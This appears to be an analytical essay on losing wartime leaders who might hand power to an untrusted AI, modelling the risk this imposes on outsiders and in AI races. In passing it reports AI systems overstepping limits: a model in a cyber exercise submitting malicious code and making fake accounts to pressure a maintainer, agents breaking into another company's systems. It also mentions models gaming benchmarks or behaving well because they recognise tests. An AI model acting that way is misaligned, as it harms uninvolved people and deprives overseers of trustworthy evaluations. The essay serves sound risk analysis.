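# Risk externalities when a leader facing ruin gambles on an untrusted AI

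## Gambling for resurrection, untrusted AI and harm to outsiders

Gambling for resurrection means choosing a risky course because it offers the only chance of escaping near-certain defeat. Political scientists use the term mainly for leaders who keep fighting wars they are losing. Artificial intelligence gives such leaders a new way to gamble. They could give an AI system real power over weapons, networks or the planning of the whole war and hope that it finds a way to win, without good reason to think it will do what they want.

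That decision ("the gamble") could save the leader, but it could also go wrong in a way that a failed offensive cannot. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might kill or disempower people far from the war, including people in neutral countries and people not yet born. No leader is known to have taken the gamble. But the incentive behind it is old and fairly well understood, and AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to check it.

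### Why losing leaders fight on

George Downs and David Rocke set out the standard account of gambling for resurrection in a 1994 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*. They treated war as a principal-agent problem, in which the public (the principal) leaves decisions to a leader (the agent) who knows more about the war and may want different things from it. Since citizens know less, they judge by results and remove a leader whose war goes badly enough. This threat discourages leaders from starting foolish wars, but it also gives a leader who is losing badly a reason to keep fighting. Once the losses are large enough that the public will remove the leader anyway, further losses bring the leader no extra punishment, while a sudden reversal of fortune would still save the leader's job. The leader can therefore stand to gain from one more offensive even when it is likelier to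 waste lives than to win and is a bad bet for the country.

Nothing in this requires the leader to be stupid or deluded. The leader may know the odds exactly.

Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of how the First World War ended, looked at leaders who had to fear exile, prison or execution as well as losing office. Prorok (2013), in a dissertation on civil wars, argued that "culpable" leaders, whom their own side and their opponents hold responsible for the war, are more likely to be punished for poor results and so have more reason to prolong a losing war. If that is right, a leader who started the war is a greater worry than a successor who inherited it, because the successor can more easily blame someone else and settle.

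It is much harder to say how often leaders act on this incentive. Argentina's military ruler Leopoldo Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 while in trouble at home, lost, and fell from power the same year. Some scholars read the invasion as a bid to rescue a failing regime, but Argentina also had a long-standing claim to the islands. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a leader who fights on because the cause seems just from one who fights on to avoid prison. The theory establishes a motive, which is reason to take the gamble seriously, but a motive isn't enough to predict whether a leader will gamble.

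### Why nobody could vouch for the AI

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its goals into it directly. The system can therefore learn ways of scoring well that differ from what the developers wanted. The result may be trivial, like a coding assistant that fakes a passing test, or as serious as a system that acts to escape human control. This problem, called misalignment, is different from misuse, where the AI does what a bad user asks, and from simple error. A losing leader has many reasons to worry about error, but the particular concern here is a capable AI that pursues goals other than the leader's.

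"Untrusted" is a weaker word than "misaligned". An untrusted system may be perfectly loyal. The trouble is that nobody can show it.

Some of the evidence available to a leader in late 2026 was alarming. In July of that year the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Among other things, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic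 puts on its general-release models were off, so nine in 43 is no guide to ordinary use. It may be a better guide to wartime use, because a leader who wants an AI to attack enemy networks will want it online with those safeguards off.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. It considers undetected severe misalignment across a model's behaviour "very unlikely" and expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Safeguards, it argues, would probably stop much of the remaining harm. The report rates the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out. Anthropic also says its argument could fail if models have hidden abilities, if they recognise tests more often than the company believes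 and behave well for that reason, or if context-dependent misalignment is harder to find, and worse, than expected.

That last possibility matters most for a leader at war, because no tester has reproduced the conditions of a real war. Anthropic also runs many of the safeguards in its argument itself, such as monitoring of internal use, isolated computing environments and review of code changes. A government that had copied or stolen a model would have only the safeguards it built itself in a hurry.

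METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They judged that the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

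This offers a losing leader little reassurance. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, there is less reason to trust it as it gets stronger, and such a leader wants the strongest model available. But winning a regional war probably takes much less capability than overpowering humanity, so some systems might be able to do the first but not the second. Nobody knows how wide that range of capability is, or how to tell during a war whether a given system falls within it.

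Better measurement would help, but Cotra (2026) observed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. The piece followed a run of misalignment incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. A war cabinet with a few weeks left can't confidently put a limit on the risk if the companies that build the models can't.

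### How likely, and how bad

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, including misalignment. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

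For misalignment, the average probability of the top level was about 17% with business as usual and 9% with the mitigations. "Catastrophic" had a particular meaning, though. It began at more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A million deaths is roughly one person in eight thousand. One very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. None of this is human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, which is what "catastrophe" means in the discussion of the gamble. The figures that Saeri and colleagues give or cite for different thresholds are far apart:

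| What counts as the bad outcome | Period | Estimated probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment reaches the study's "catastrophic" level, business as usual | Five years to 2030 | About 17% |
| The same, with pragmatic mitigations | Five years to 2030 | 9% |
| Forecasting tournaments, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Human extinction from AI, in one such tournament | This century | About 3% |

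The threshold can't explain the whole spread, because the people giving the estimates differ too. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The panel also disagreed more about misalignment than about some other risks, since there is no historical record to base an estimate on. So it would be a mistake to quote 9% as the chance that a misaligned AI ends human control by 2030, or to treat the low figures as settled.

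### From smoke to risk

Suppose a cloth factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing and harms their lungs. Running at full output earns the owner an extra $1 million a year and does $3 million of damage downwind. The owner, who counts cotton, wages and cloth sales but not the damage from the smoke, runs at full output. Economists call the $3 million an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decider and that the decider leaves out. The usual remedies make the owner take this cost into account, for example by taxing the smoke or letting the neighbours sue.

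Suppose that instead of smoke, the neighbours face a tank of explosive chemicals that has one chance in a thousand, each year, of destroying their town, a loss of $5 billion. In nearly every year nothing happens and they have no damage to show a court, but the owner has still imposed an expected loss on them of $5 million a year. If a safer tank would cost the owner $1 million a year, an owner who ignores the danger to the town saves the million and leaves the town with an expected loss five times as large. This is a risk externality, a chance of harm that falls on people who took no part in the decision and that the decider does not count. An owner who lived beside the tank would count some of the danger, and only the uncounted part would be external.

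Desperate leaders imposed risks on outsiders long before AI existed. In February 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones, hoping to starve Britain into peace before the United States could turn the war against Germany. Norwegian sailors drowned, though Norway had nothing to gain from the gamble. The damage was terrible, but it was limited and ended with the war, whereas the damage from an AI catastrophe has no such limit.

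In the Delphi study, too, the people most at risk are not the ones with the most control. Experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments as the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues point out that this split is normal. Airline passengers, for example, don't design aircraft. Other dangerous industries manage the split with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, but for AI these are new or missing. The experts looked largely to governments to fill the gap, but in the gamble a government is itself putting outsiders at risk, like the factory owner.

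### States A, B and C

Suppose State A is losing a war to State B, and A's leader expects death or prison when the war ends. Officials offer the leader an AI system, perhaps built at home or stolen, that could take over A's cyber operations, its drones and much of its strategy. The system is only useful if it acts faster than human staff can check its decisions, so the leader would have to lift most of the usual approvals. It might win the war, but it might also cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows whose goals it would serve once it had that much power. State C is neutral and has no say in whether A uses the system.

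The system might do as the leader wishes and win the war, or do so and still lose. It might also prove misaligned and cause a catastrophe. Lesser disasters are possible too, such as an attack on C's power grid that the leader never ordered. If A wins, the leader lives and C gains little or nothing, but in a catastrophe C loses everything that A and B lose. C is one of the outsiders, meaning everyone exposed to the gamble except the leader and the leader's enemy. A's own civilians are outsiders too. The leader hasn't asked them about the gamble, which some might want, while others might much prefer to surrender.

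In a real case, A's leader probably wouldn't decide alone, and a general might refuse to connect the system. B might have its own AI. Officials in A's government would disagree about the chance of catastrophe, and those who most want to believe in the system would probably be the closest to the leader.

C can't simply use the Delphi percentages for that chance, either, because they cover all uses of AI worldwide over five years. C needs to know the chance of catastrophe given that someone gives a capable, barely supervised system the task of winning a war. That chance may have been very small for the models of mid-2026, if METR's reviewers were right about their limits. There is no good estimate for stronger models.

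## The gap between the leader's loss and everyone's loss

Nobody can tell A's leader how likely the AI is to cause a catastrophe, but we can work out how high that chance would have to be before the leader rejected the system. If the leader cares only about their own fate, this threshold depends on how bad defeat would be and how likely the AI is to bring victory, not on how many other people might die.

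### The leader's rule

Put the outcomes on one scale that measures how much the leader wants each of them. Victory is worth 1, defeat d and catastrophe c, with c below d and d below 1. Assume for simplicity that refusing the AI means certain defeat. If the leader accepts, there is a chance p of victory and a chance q of catastrophe, and otherwise the leader loses the war just as before. The expected value of the gamble (the average of the outcomes, weighted by their chances) is

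p + qc + (1 − p − q)d

Refusing is worth d. Subtracting d from both gives the rule that the leader gambles when

p(1 − d) > q(d − c)

The left side is the chance of victory times what winning adds to losing. The right side is the chance of catastrophe times d − c, which is the private downside, meaning how much worse off the decider is if the gamble fails than if the decider had declined it. If the gamble fails through ordinary defeat, the private downside is zero, because the leader was going to lose anyway. Rearranging the rule gives a limit:

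highest tolerable q = p(1 − d)/(d − c)

The values on the scale represent choices the leader would make. If c is 0 and d is 0.5, the leader is indifferent between certain defeat and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) expresses the same preference as a single number, π. A player gets −1 for catastrophe, 0 for losing and π for winning, so π is the ratio of catastrophe risk to chance of victory at which the player is indifferent. In the notation used here, π equals (1 − d)/(d − c), and the leader's limit is p times π.

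Suppose the AI offers a one-in-ten chance of victory (p = 0.1) and c is 0. The last column treats catastrophe as extinction, so it multiplies the limit by a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Value of defeat to the leader (d) | Highest tolerable chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 43 million |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 205 million |
| 0.5 | 10% | 820 million |
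| 0.2 | 40% | 3.3 billion |
| 0.05 | 190%, so no risk deters | Up to 7.4 billion |

The 190% limit is higher than any risk of catastrophe the leader could face. Victory has a 10% chance, so q can't go above 90%. Even if every failure were a catastrophe, the gamble would still be worth 0.1 to this leader, twice as much as defeat. When c is 0, any leader whose d is lower than p would also prefer the gamble at every possible q.

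These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured d for a real leader, but there is some evidence about what happens to leaders who fall. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) traced 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003 and recorded the worst that happened to each within a year of leaving office. Of those who left according to their country's rules, 8% suffered exile, prison or death. Of those who lost power against the rules, mostly through coups, revolts and other uses of force, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison, 18% were killed and only 20% went unpunished. Defeat in a war or a crisis made leaders more likely to lose power against the rules.

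Suppose a leader values an unpunished retirement at 0.7, exile at 0.5, prison at 0.2 and death at 0. Averaging over the fates of the leaders who fell irregularly gives a d of about 0.39 and a highest tolerable q of about 16%. That is frightening, but it is far from the bottom row of the table, which fits a leader who expects to be executed, because most overthrown leaders are not executed.

It is also possible for c to be higher than d. A misaligned AI might take permanent control of the world and leave people alive, and a leader who expected execution after a defeat might prefer that outcome. The private downside would then be negative, and a higher q would make the gamble more attractive.

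### What everyone else stands to lose

The collective downside is the same difference summed over everyone affected. If we count only people now alive and take catastrophe to mean extinction, it is about 8.2 billion lives. At q = 10%, the expected toll is 820 million deaths, which averages a 90% chance that the AI kills nobody in this way and a 10% chance that it kills everyone.

The leader with d = 0.5 just breaks even at that point. Some of the other people might also gain from A's victory. Suppose, generously, that it would save ten million of them from a massacre. A one-in-ten chance of doing so would save a million lives in expectation. The expected death toll from catastrophe reaches a million when q is only about 0.012%, or one in 8,200, and the leader's private limit is about 800 times higher than that.

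Models of AI races can make this gap look small. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) compares a developer who counts only its own loss from ruin, D, with a benevolent planner who counts everyone's. The planner counts a loss of 2D because the model contains only the two rivals. That difference is enough to prove that even a developer who fully accounts for its own ruin will deploy too early. But if people outside the race each lose as much as a rival does, the planner's total is billions of times D.

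### Where the gap comes from

One source of the gap is that a person can die only once. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) give each individual a yearly chance m of dying alone and a yearly chance M of dying along with everyone else. The individual survives the year with probability (1 − m)(1 − M), and a purely selfish person has no reason to treat the two risks differently. If a leader has a 10% chance of surviving the year, an additional 10% risk of human extinction lowers that chance to 9%. For a healthy citizen of neutral C, with a 1% risk of death, the same added risk lowers the chance of survival from 99% to about 89%, a loss about ten times as large as that of the leader who makes the decision.

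A gap can exist without desperation, because a leader with a safe retirement waiting would still leave out nearly all the harm if strangers counted for nothing in the decision. Economists often write a person's welfare as the value of the person's own consumption plus the value of everybody else's, each multiplied by an altruism weight. If the weights on strangers are all zero, 8.2 billion people drop out of the sum. In experiments, people usually give strangers some weight, but less than they give those close to them. *Social Discounting* reports that the money people would give up so that somebody else could have $75 fell as that person became more socially distant, following a hyperbola, which drops steeply at first and then flattens without reaching zero.

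The last source of the gap is that nobody could punish the leader after an extinction. A factory owner who blows up a town may go to prison, and the thought of prison makes the owner more careful. But as Tan points out, liability that depends on the existential event itself is useless because nobody will be alive to pay.

Punishment can stop deterring leaders at losses far smaller than extinction, once they have nothing left to forfeit. Lawyers would call such leaders judgment-proof. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared democracies, dictatorships and the mixed regimes between them. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also face exile, prison or death whether they lost a war moderately or disastrously, so they had little reason to accept a moderate defeat. Wars that these regimes were losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides.

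The penalties that can still reach a leader mostly follow defeat. Krcmaric argues that the growing threat of international prosecution has closed off safe exile for leaders responsible for atrocities, and so encourages them to cling to power and gamble. The evidence is that after Britain arrested the former Chilean ruler Augusto Pinochet in 1998, culpable leaders were less likely to go into exile than before, and civil wars lasted longer. If losing the option of exile lowers d from 0.5 to 0.2, the table's limit on the risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 40%. Despite this drawback, the threat of trial may be worth having, since it could discourage atrocities in the first place.

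Each of these sources widens the gap, but a leader who gave strangers' losses the same weight as their own would have no gap, even when facing execution and beyond the reach of any court. The size of the gap therefore depends a lot on how much the leader cares about other people.

### Bounded and unbounded losses

The selfish leader's loss is bounded, since it can't exceed d − c. Everyone's loss is bounded too, if only living people count and each life has a finite value, because at most 8.2 billion lives can be lost. Tan calls the ruin that a misaligned AI might cause "unbounded", which isn't true under these assumptions.

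The loss can exceed that ceiling only if we count people who don't exist yet, and its size then depends on assumptions about the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner derive a test for whether the future has a finite expected value, given a population that grows at rate n and faces a constant extinction risk M in each period. If welfare per person stays constant and later people count as much as present ones, the value is finite as long as (1 − M)(1 + n) is less than 1. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a steady population, the future is worth about 1,000 years of the present population's welfare. If the population grows by 0.05% a year, it is worth about 2,000. At 0.2% growth the expected value is infinite, because population growth outpaces the extinction risk. That result requires the population to grow forever, which is impossible on a finite planet.

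Discounting, or counting welfare for less only because it comes later, can also keep the sum finite. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner can let a transformative AI take over, which speeds up economic growth but ends in human extinction at a known date. With a discount rate of 3% a year, growth of 30% and fairly strong risk aversion, the planner accepts certain extinction so long as it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. Without discounting, a future in which humans never die out has infinite value, and no finite burst of growth can make up for losing it. Whether people not yet born should count for less is an ethical question.

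Economists also use "bounded" for a cap on how good any single moment can be. In the same model, if the planner's risk aversion is above 1, the value of each moment approaches a ceiling as riches grow. So with risk aversion of 1.5 or 2, the planner tolerates almost no risk of immediate extinction, even for an age of abundance. But the total value can still be unlimited if there are endlessly many moments and nobody discounts them.

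Counting only the 8.2 billion people already alive is enough to show a very large gap between the leader's loss and everyone's, so the case against the gamble doesn't need to treat extinction as an infinite loss. Doing so would make it impossible to compare the leader's options by expected loss, because refusing the AI also leaves some risk of extinction from other causes, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss has the same expected loss as a one-in-ten chance.

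### What a little concern would change

The best objection is that the selfish leader in the table has to be extremely selfish. A leader who values each stranger's life at one billionth of their own is close to totally indifferent to strangers. But there are 8.2 billion strangers, so their deaths together count as much as about eight of the leader's own. If the leader's own life is worth the full distance from 0 to 1 on the scale, adding these deaths to the leader's own lowers c from 0 to about −8.2. The next table applies the same rule with different weights, again with p = 0.1.

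| Weight on each stranger's life | Everyone else's death, in leader's own deaths | Highest tolerable q, d = 0.5 | Highest tolerable q, d = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 10% | No limit |
| One trillionth | 0.008 | 9.8% | No limit |
| One ten-billionth | 0.8 | 3.8% | 11% |
| One billionth | 8.2 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| One millionth | 8,200 | 1 in 164,000 | 1 in 86,000 |

At one billionth, the leader who would previously have accepted any risk refuses anything above 1.2%. Desperation also matters much less. The leader facing the gallows tolerates only about twice as much risk as the d = 0.5 leader.

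These too are only illustrations, but the weights people reveal in practice are far higher than a billionth. In *Why World Redistribution Fails*, Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki calculated that American foreign aid implies a weight on people in other countries as low as 1/2000 of the weight on an American. That low figure may partly reflect a belief that most aid is wasted. If a leader values a compatriot's life at a millionth of the leader's own, and a foreigner's at 1/2000 as much as a compatriot's, the deaths of all the foreigners in the world still count as about four of the leader's own, before any compatriots are added.

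Ordinary people are much more generous. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between someone close to them and a stranger, or between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26% to 46% across countries, though 17% of people gave that person no more than a fifth across their decisions. Respondents couldn't keep any of the money, so their answers show how they weigh other people against each other, not how they would weigh a stranger against themselves. Leaders also aren't a random sample of the population. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to decide whether to deploy transformative AI. They think these people's careers and public appearances suggest an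 unusually low aversion to existential risk, but they didn't measure it.

The objection holds even if the leader doesn't care about strangers. With d at 0.05, a leader who loves five people as much as their own life, cares about nobody else and expects all five to survive the defeat stops at just under 2%. Growiec and Prettner make the general point that something of a person can live on in their children after the person dies, but not after humanity goes extinct.

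There is also some wartime evidence. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, learned that a bomb might conceivably ignite the oceans or the air. By his own account, he thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity, which in Polborn's terms is a π of zero. Compton later settled on a limit of about three in a million. If the bomb had raised the chance of winning the war by ten percentage points, that limit would imply a π of 0.00003. Polborn also quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister and a self-serving witness, who wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect of turning the earth into a glowing star. Neither Compton nor Hitler was facing personal ruin in 1942, so these cases show that people at war can care about the end of the world, but not that a cornered leader would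 care enough to be deterred.

The original argument therefore holds only if the leader cares about almost nobody, does not believe in the risk, or fails to feel the difference between a hundred deaths and eight billion.

A leader might care about almost nobody, but that is a strong assumption. A remark by Vladimir Putin is sometimes read this way. According to Meduza's *Contrary to public opinion, President Putin is not in favor of nuclear annihilation* (2018), he asked in an interview, "Why would we want a world where there's no Russia?" In Business Insider's fuller version, he also acknowledged that nuclear war would be a global catastrophe for humanity. He was talking about retaliation against an attack already under way, and leaders have good reason to threaten retaliation whether or not they would carry it out. Taken at face value, though, the remark describes someone for whom national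 destruction is nearly as bad as the end of the world, so that d is only slightly greater than c. Even then, it concerns national destruction, and a country usually survives losing a regional war.

Insensitivity to numbers is more plausible. *Compassion Fade* reports that people feel and give the most when a single child is in need. *The Risks We Dread* describes people's fear of a threat to their own community rising as the possible death toll goes from 10 to 100, then staying about the same at 1,000. Suppose a leader gives each of the first hundred victims a thousandth of the weight of the leader's own life, and feels nothing more for the rest. All the other deaths together then weigh only a tenth as much as the leader's own, and the leader with d = 0.05 tolerates a 63% chance of catastrophe. But the evidence is mixed, since *The elusive power of the individual victim* did not find that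 charitable appeals work better with one victim than with many. Findings about donors may also not apply to a war cabinet. Someone unmoved by statistics may still recoil from the idea that everyone dies, as Compton did.

Disbelief is the most likely of the three, because even an ordinary person is capable of it. Growiec and Prettner observe that people easily dismiss a risk with no precedent as speculation, however large it is. Even careful calculation may not help much. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" to suppose anyone could calculate the danger from the first bomb as just under three in a million, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Physicists had the wrong model for a later hydrogen bomb, which exploded with two and a half times the force they had calculated. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by much more than that, and a desperate leader can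 choose among them.

A leader who cares a little about others, and would refuse a 1.2% risk, may decide the risk is only 0.1% and go ahead. If it is really 5%, the expected toll is 410 million people. The gap in stakes also affects how much effort the leader puts into measuring the risk. A wholly selfish leader with d at 0.05 would gamble whatever a safety test showed, so to that leader the test isn't worth a day's delay. The slightly concerned leader has a reason to test, but would need to know whether the risk is above or below 1.2%, and no existing test is that precise.

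## How competition lets the most reckless side set the risk

So far, only A's leader has had a choice to make, while B has been winning the war. But B may have an AI of its own, and then each side has to decide how much freedom to give its system while guessing what the other will do. Two economic models suggest that this makes the situation much worse. In Polborn's model, the side that most wants to win drives the other to match its level of risk. In Tan's, neither side takes account of how bad a catastrophe would be, even though it would ruin them both. Both results follow from the models' assumptions, but it is much less clear that those assumptions hold in a war that one side is losing.

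### The loosest restraints set the danger

In Polborn's model, two or more rivals each build a version of the same dangerous technology and choose how loosely to restrain it. This choice is a number, x, which for AI measures how much the system may do on its own. A higher x makes the system stronger, but if any rival's x reaches a threshold that nobody knows beforehand, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

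So only the highest x matters for safety. If A drops its restraints and B keeps its own tight, the risk is the same as if both had dropped them. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. A sea wall around an island is another example, since the sea comes in over the lowest stretch however high the rest is.

Winning depends on relative strength. If there is no catastrophe, a rival's chance of winning is its own x^α divided by the sum of all rivals' x^α. The exponent α measures how decisive a small lead is. With two rivals, a side whose x is 10% higher wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30. As in the rule for a single leader, a side gets π for winning, 0 for losing and −1 for a catastrophe.

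Suppose B starts with tighter restraints than A. Loosening them to A's level makes B more likely to win without making a catastrophe more likely, because A's x already sets that risk. B therefore loosens its restraints, and A would do the same if its own were tighter. So in any equilibrium (an outcome in which no side gains by changing its own choice alone), both sides have the same x, even if B fears a catastrophe far more than A does.

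The shared x depends on which side would want to exceed it. A side that goes a little higher raises both its chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe, and the side with the highest π is the first to find that trade worthwhile. A level of x is an equilibrium only if that side is content to stay there. The other sides' values of π make no difference, so the risk would stay the same even if B replaced its government with a far more cautious one.

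Polborn works through a simple case in which the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. For two rivals, the formula for the equilibrium risk simplifies to

risk = απ/(απ + 2π + 4)

where π belongs to the more reckless side. The table also gives the value of defeat, d, that corresponds to each π for a leader who puts catastrophe at 0 and victory at 1.

| Value of defeat to the more reckless leader (d) | Prize value (π) | Risk of catastrophe, α = 3 | Risk of catastrophe, α = 30 |
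| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.91 | 0.1 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 58% | 93% |
| Approaching 0 | Grows without limit | Approaches 60% | Approaches 94% |

Polborn plots only the case where π is 0.1. The lower rows come from putting larger values of π into the same formula, and they hold only if the technology can be that dangerous. If a completely unrestrained system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, no row can go above 20%.

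In the top row, each side has an even chance of winning if the world survives. Each would have had the same chance if both had kept their restraints equally tight, so neither gains anything from the 6.7% risk. Each has an expected payoff of −0.02, which is worse than losing safely.

The formula also gives only the least dangerous equilibrium. Total recklessness is an equilibrium too, because once both sides have removed every restraint, neither gains by restoring its own. Polborn points out that rivals who move in turn can avoid this outcome, because the first can choose the lower level of risk and expect the second to match it.

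### Why two rivals can be worse than ten

Polborn finds that adding rivals lowers the risk of catastrophe, at least when π is no higher than 1. This differs from pollution, where adding factories to a valley usually makes the smoke worse because each owner breathes a smaller share of the total. In a catastrophe, each side loses its own survival, however many others die with it. And the more rivals there are, the less likely a slightly stronger system is to beat all of them, so each side has less to gain from loosening its system's restraints. With π at 0.1 and α at 3, the risk falls from 6.7% with two rivals to 6.1% with three and 2.6% with ten.

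The "two is worst" result applies to rivals who can tolerate defeat. Its condition on π seems mild because even a π of 1, which corresponds to a d of 0.5, is unusual. A leader with that d would just accept a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, which Polborn expects almost everybody to refuse. But a leader who expects prison or execution may have a much lower d, and so a higher π. With a π of 5, adding a third rival raises the risk from 52% to 56%. Such a leader would mainly lose the chance of winning in a catastrophe, and a third rival reduces that chance, so the leader has less to lose.

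However many rivals there are, total recklessness is the only equilibrium if decisiveness (α) is high enough, even if every side cares very little about winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used a different model, in which states may or may not know how capable their rivals are. They also found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

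The weakest part of Polborn's argument, when applied to A and B, is the claim that B has to match A. It assumes that both systems have the same hidden threshold, so B's system adds no danger as long as it is no looser than A's. That may be roughly right if both sides trained their systems in similar ways and the systems have the same flaws. But if each system had an independent 33% chance of causing a catastrophe, B would raise the total risk from 33% to 56% by matching A. A government with a π of 0.1 would refuse to add 22 percentage points of catastrophe risk even for a certain victory, so B would hold back. A's leader could still endanger everyone, but would no longer lead B to take the same risk, and against a weaker opponent might not need to loosen A's restraints so far.

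Real systems probably share some flaws and have some accidents of their own. The model also assumes the rivals start out even, whereas A is already losing. The weakest-link problem remains despite these objections, because however careful B is, it can't bring the risk to itself or to neutral C below the level that A's leader chooses.

### How a shared loss can cancel out

Tan asks when a side should deploy an AI that may not be safe, given that its rival might deploy first. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, s the chance that the AI is safe and k the share of the prize that goes to the side that comes second. If the AI turns out to be unsafe, each side loses D. The expected payoffs are

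deploying first: (1 − k)sV − (1 − s)D − I

coming second: ksV − (1 − s)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − s)D, is in both lines, because whoever comes second suffers the catastrophe too. When a side compares the two payoffs, that loss cancels. Going first is better whenever V is above

I/((1 − 2k)s)

and D isn't in this expression. A side that asked instead whether deploying was worth anything at all, compared with a world where nobody deployed, would want V to be above

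(I + (1 − s)D)/((1 − k)s)

Suppose the side that comes second gets none of the prize, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying costs 1 and D is 100. A side will race for any prize above 1.25, but deploying has a positive value only for prizes above 26.25. If the prize is 10, deploying first is worth −13 and coming second is worth −20, so each side prefers to deploy, even though both would get 0 if neither did. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

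Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper threshold to 251.25 and leaves the lower one, the racing threshold, at 1.25. Tan describes this as the suicide region growing with the danger. The region grows because a bigger catastrophe turns more of the deployments that would have happened anyway into bad bets, not because it makes anyone keener to deploy. The chance of catastrophe does affect the decision to deploy, because a side that deploys an unsafe AI wins no prize. If s falls from 80% to 40%, the racing threshold doubles to 2.5.

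Under nuclear deterrence, Tan explains, a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive because its enemy fears retaliation. The loss from a failed strike therefore counts only against striking, so more destructive weapons make both states more cautious. With AI, Tan argues, holding back protects nobody, because the rival's unsafe system kills both sides anyway.

### When holding back does lower the risk

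That last claim is true only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might also wait, then a side that holds back prevents some catastrophes, and D returns to the calculation. Tan's model is easy to extend. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys an equally unsafe AI if this side doesn't, and suppose again that the second side gets nothing and that both get 0 if nobody deploys. Then the lowest prize worth deploying for is

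(I + (1 − r)(1 − s)D)/s

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (r) | Lowest prize worth deploying for, D = 100 | Lowest prize worth deploying for, D = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 26.25 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 251.25 |
| 50% | 13.75 | 1,251.25 |
| 0% | 26.25 | 2,501.25 |

The cancellation is complete only in the first row. With the larger D, a 1% chance that the rival would have waited raises the threshold 21-fold. A small doubt about what the rival would have done matters more as the possible catastrophe gets bigger, so "they would have done it anyway" becomes a weaker excuse.

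Tan concedes that if reliable monitoring shows the rival can't deploy for a long time, a side can again consider whether deploying is worth the risk. But Tan also warns that monitoring can backfire near the end of a race, when a side that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. War makes this worse, since A's leader may learn that B will have a trusted system in six months and decide to act now.

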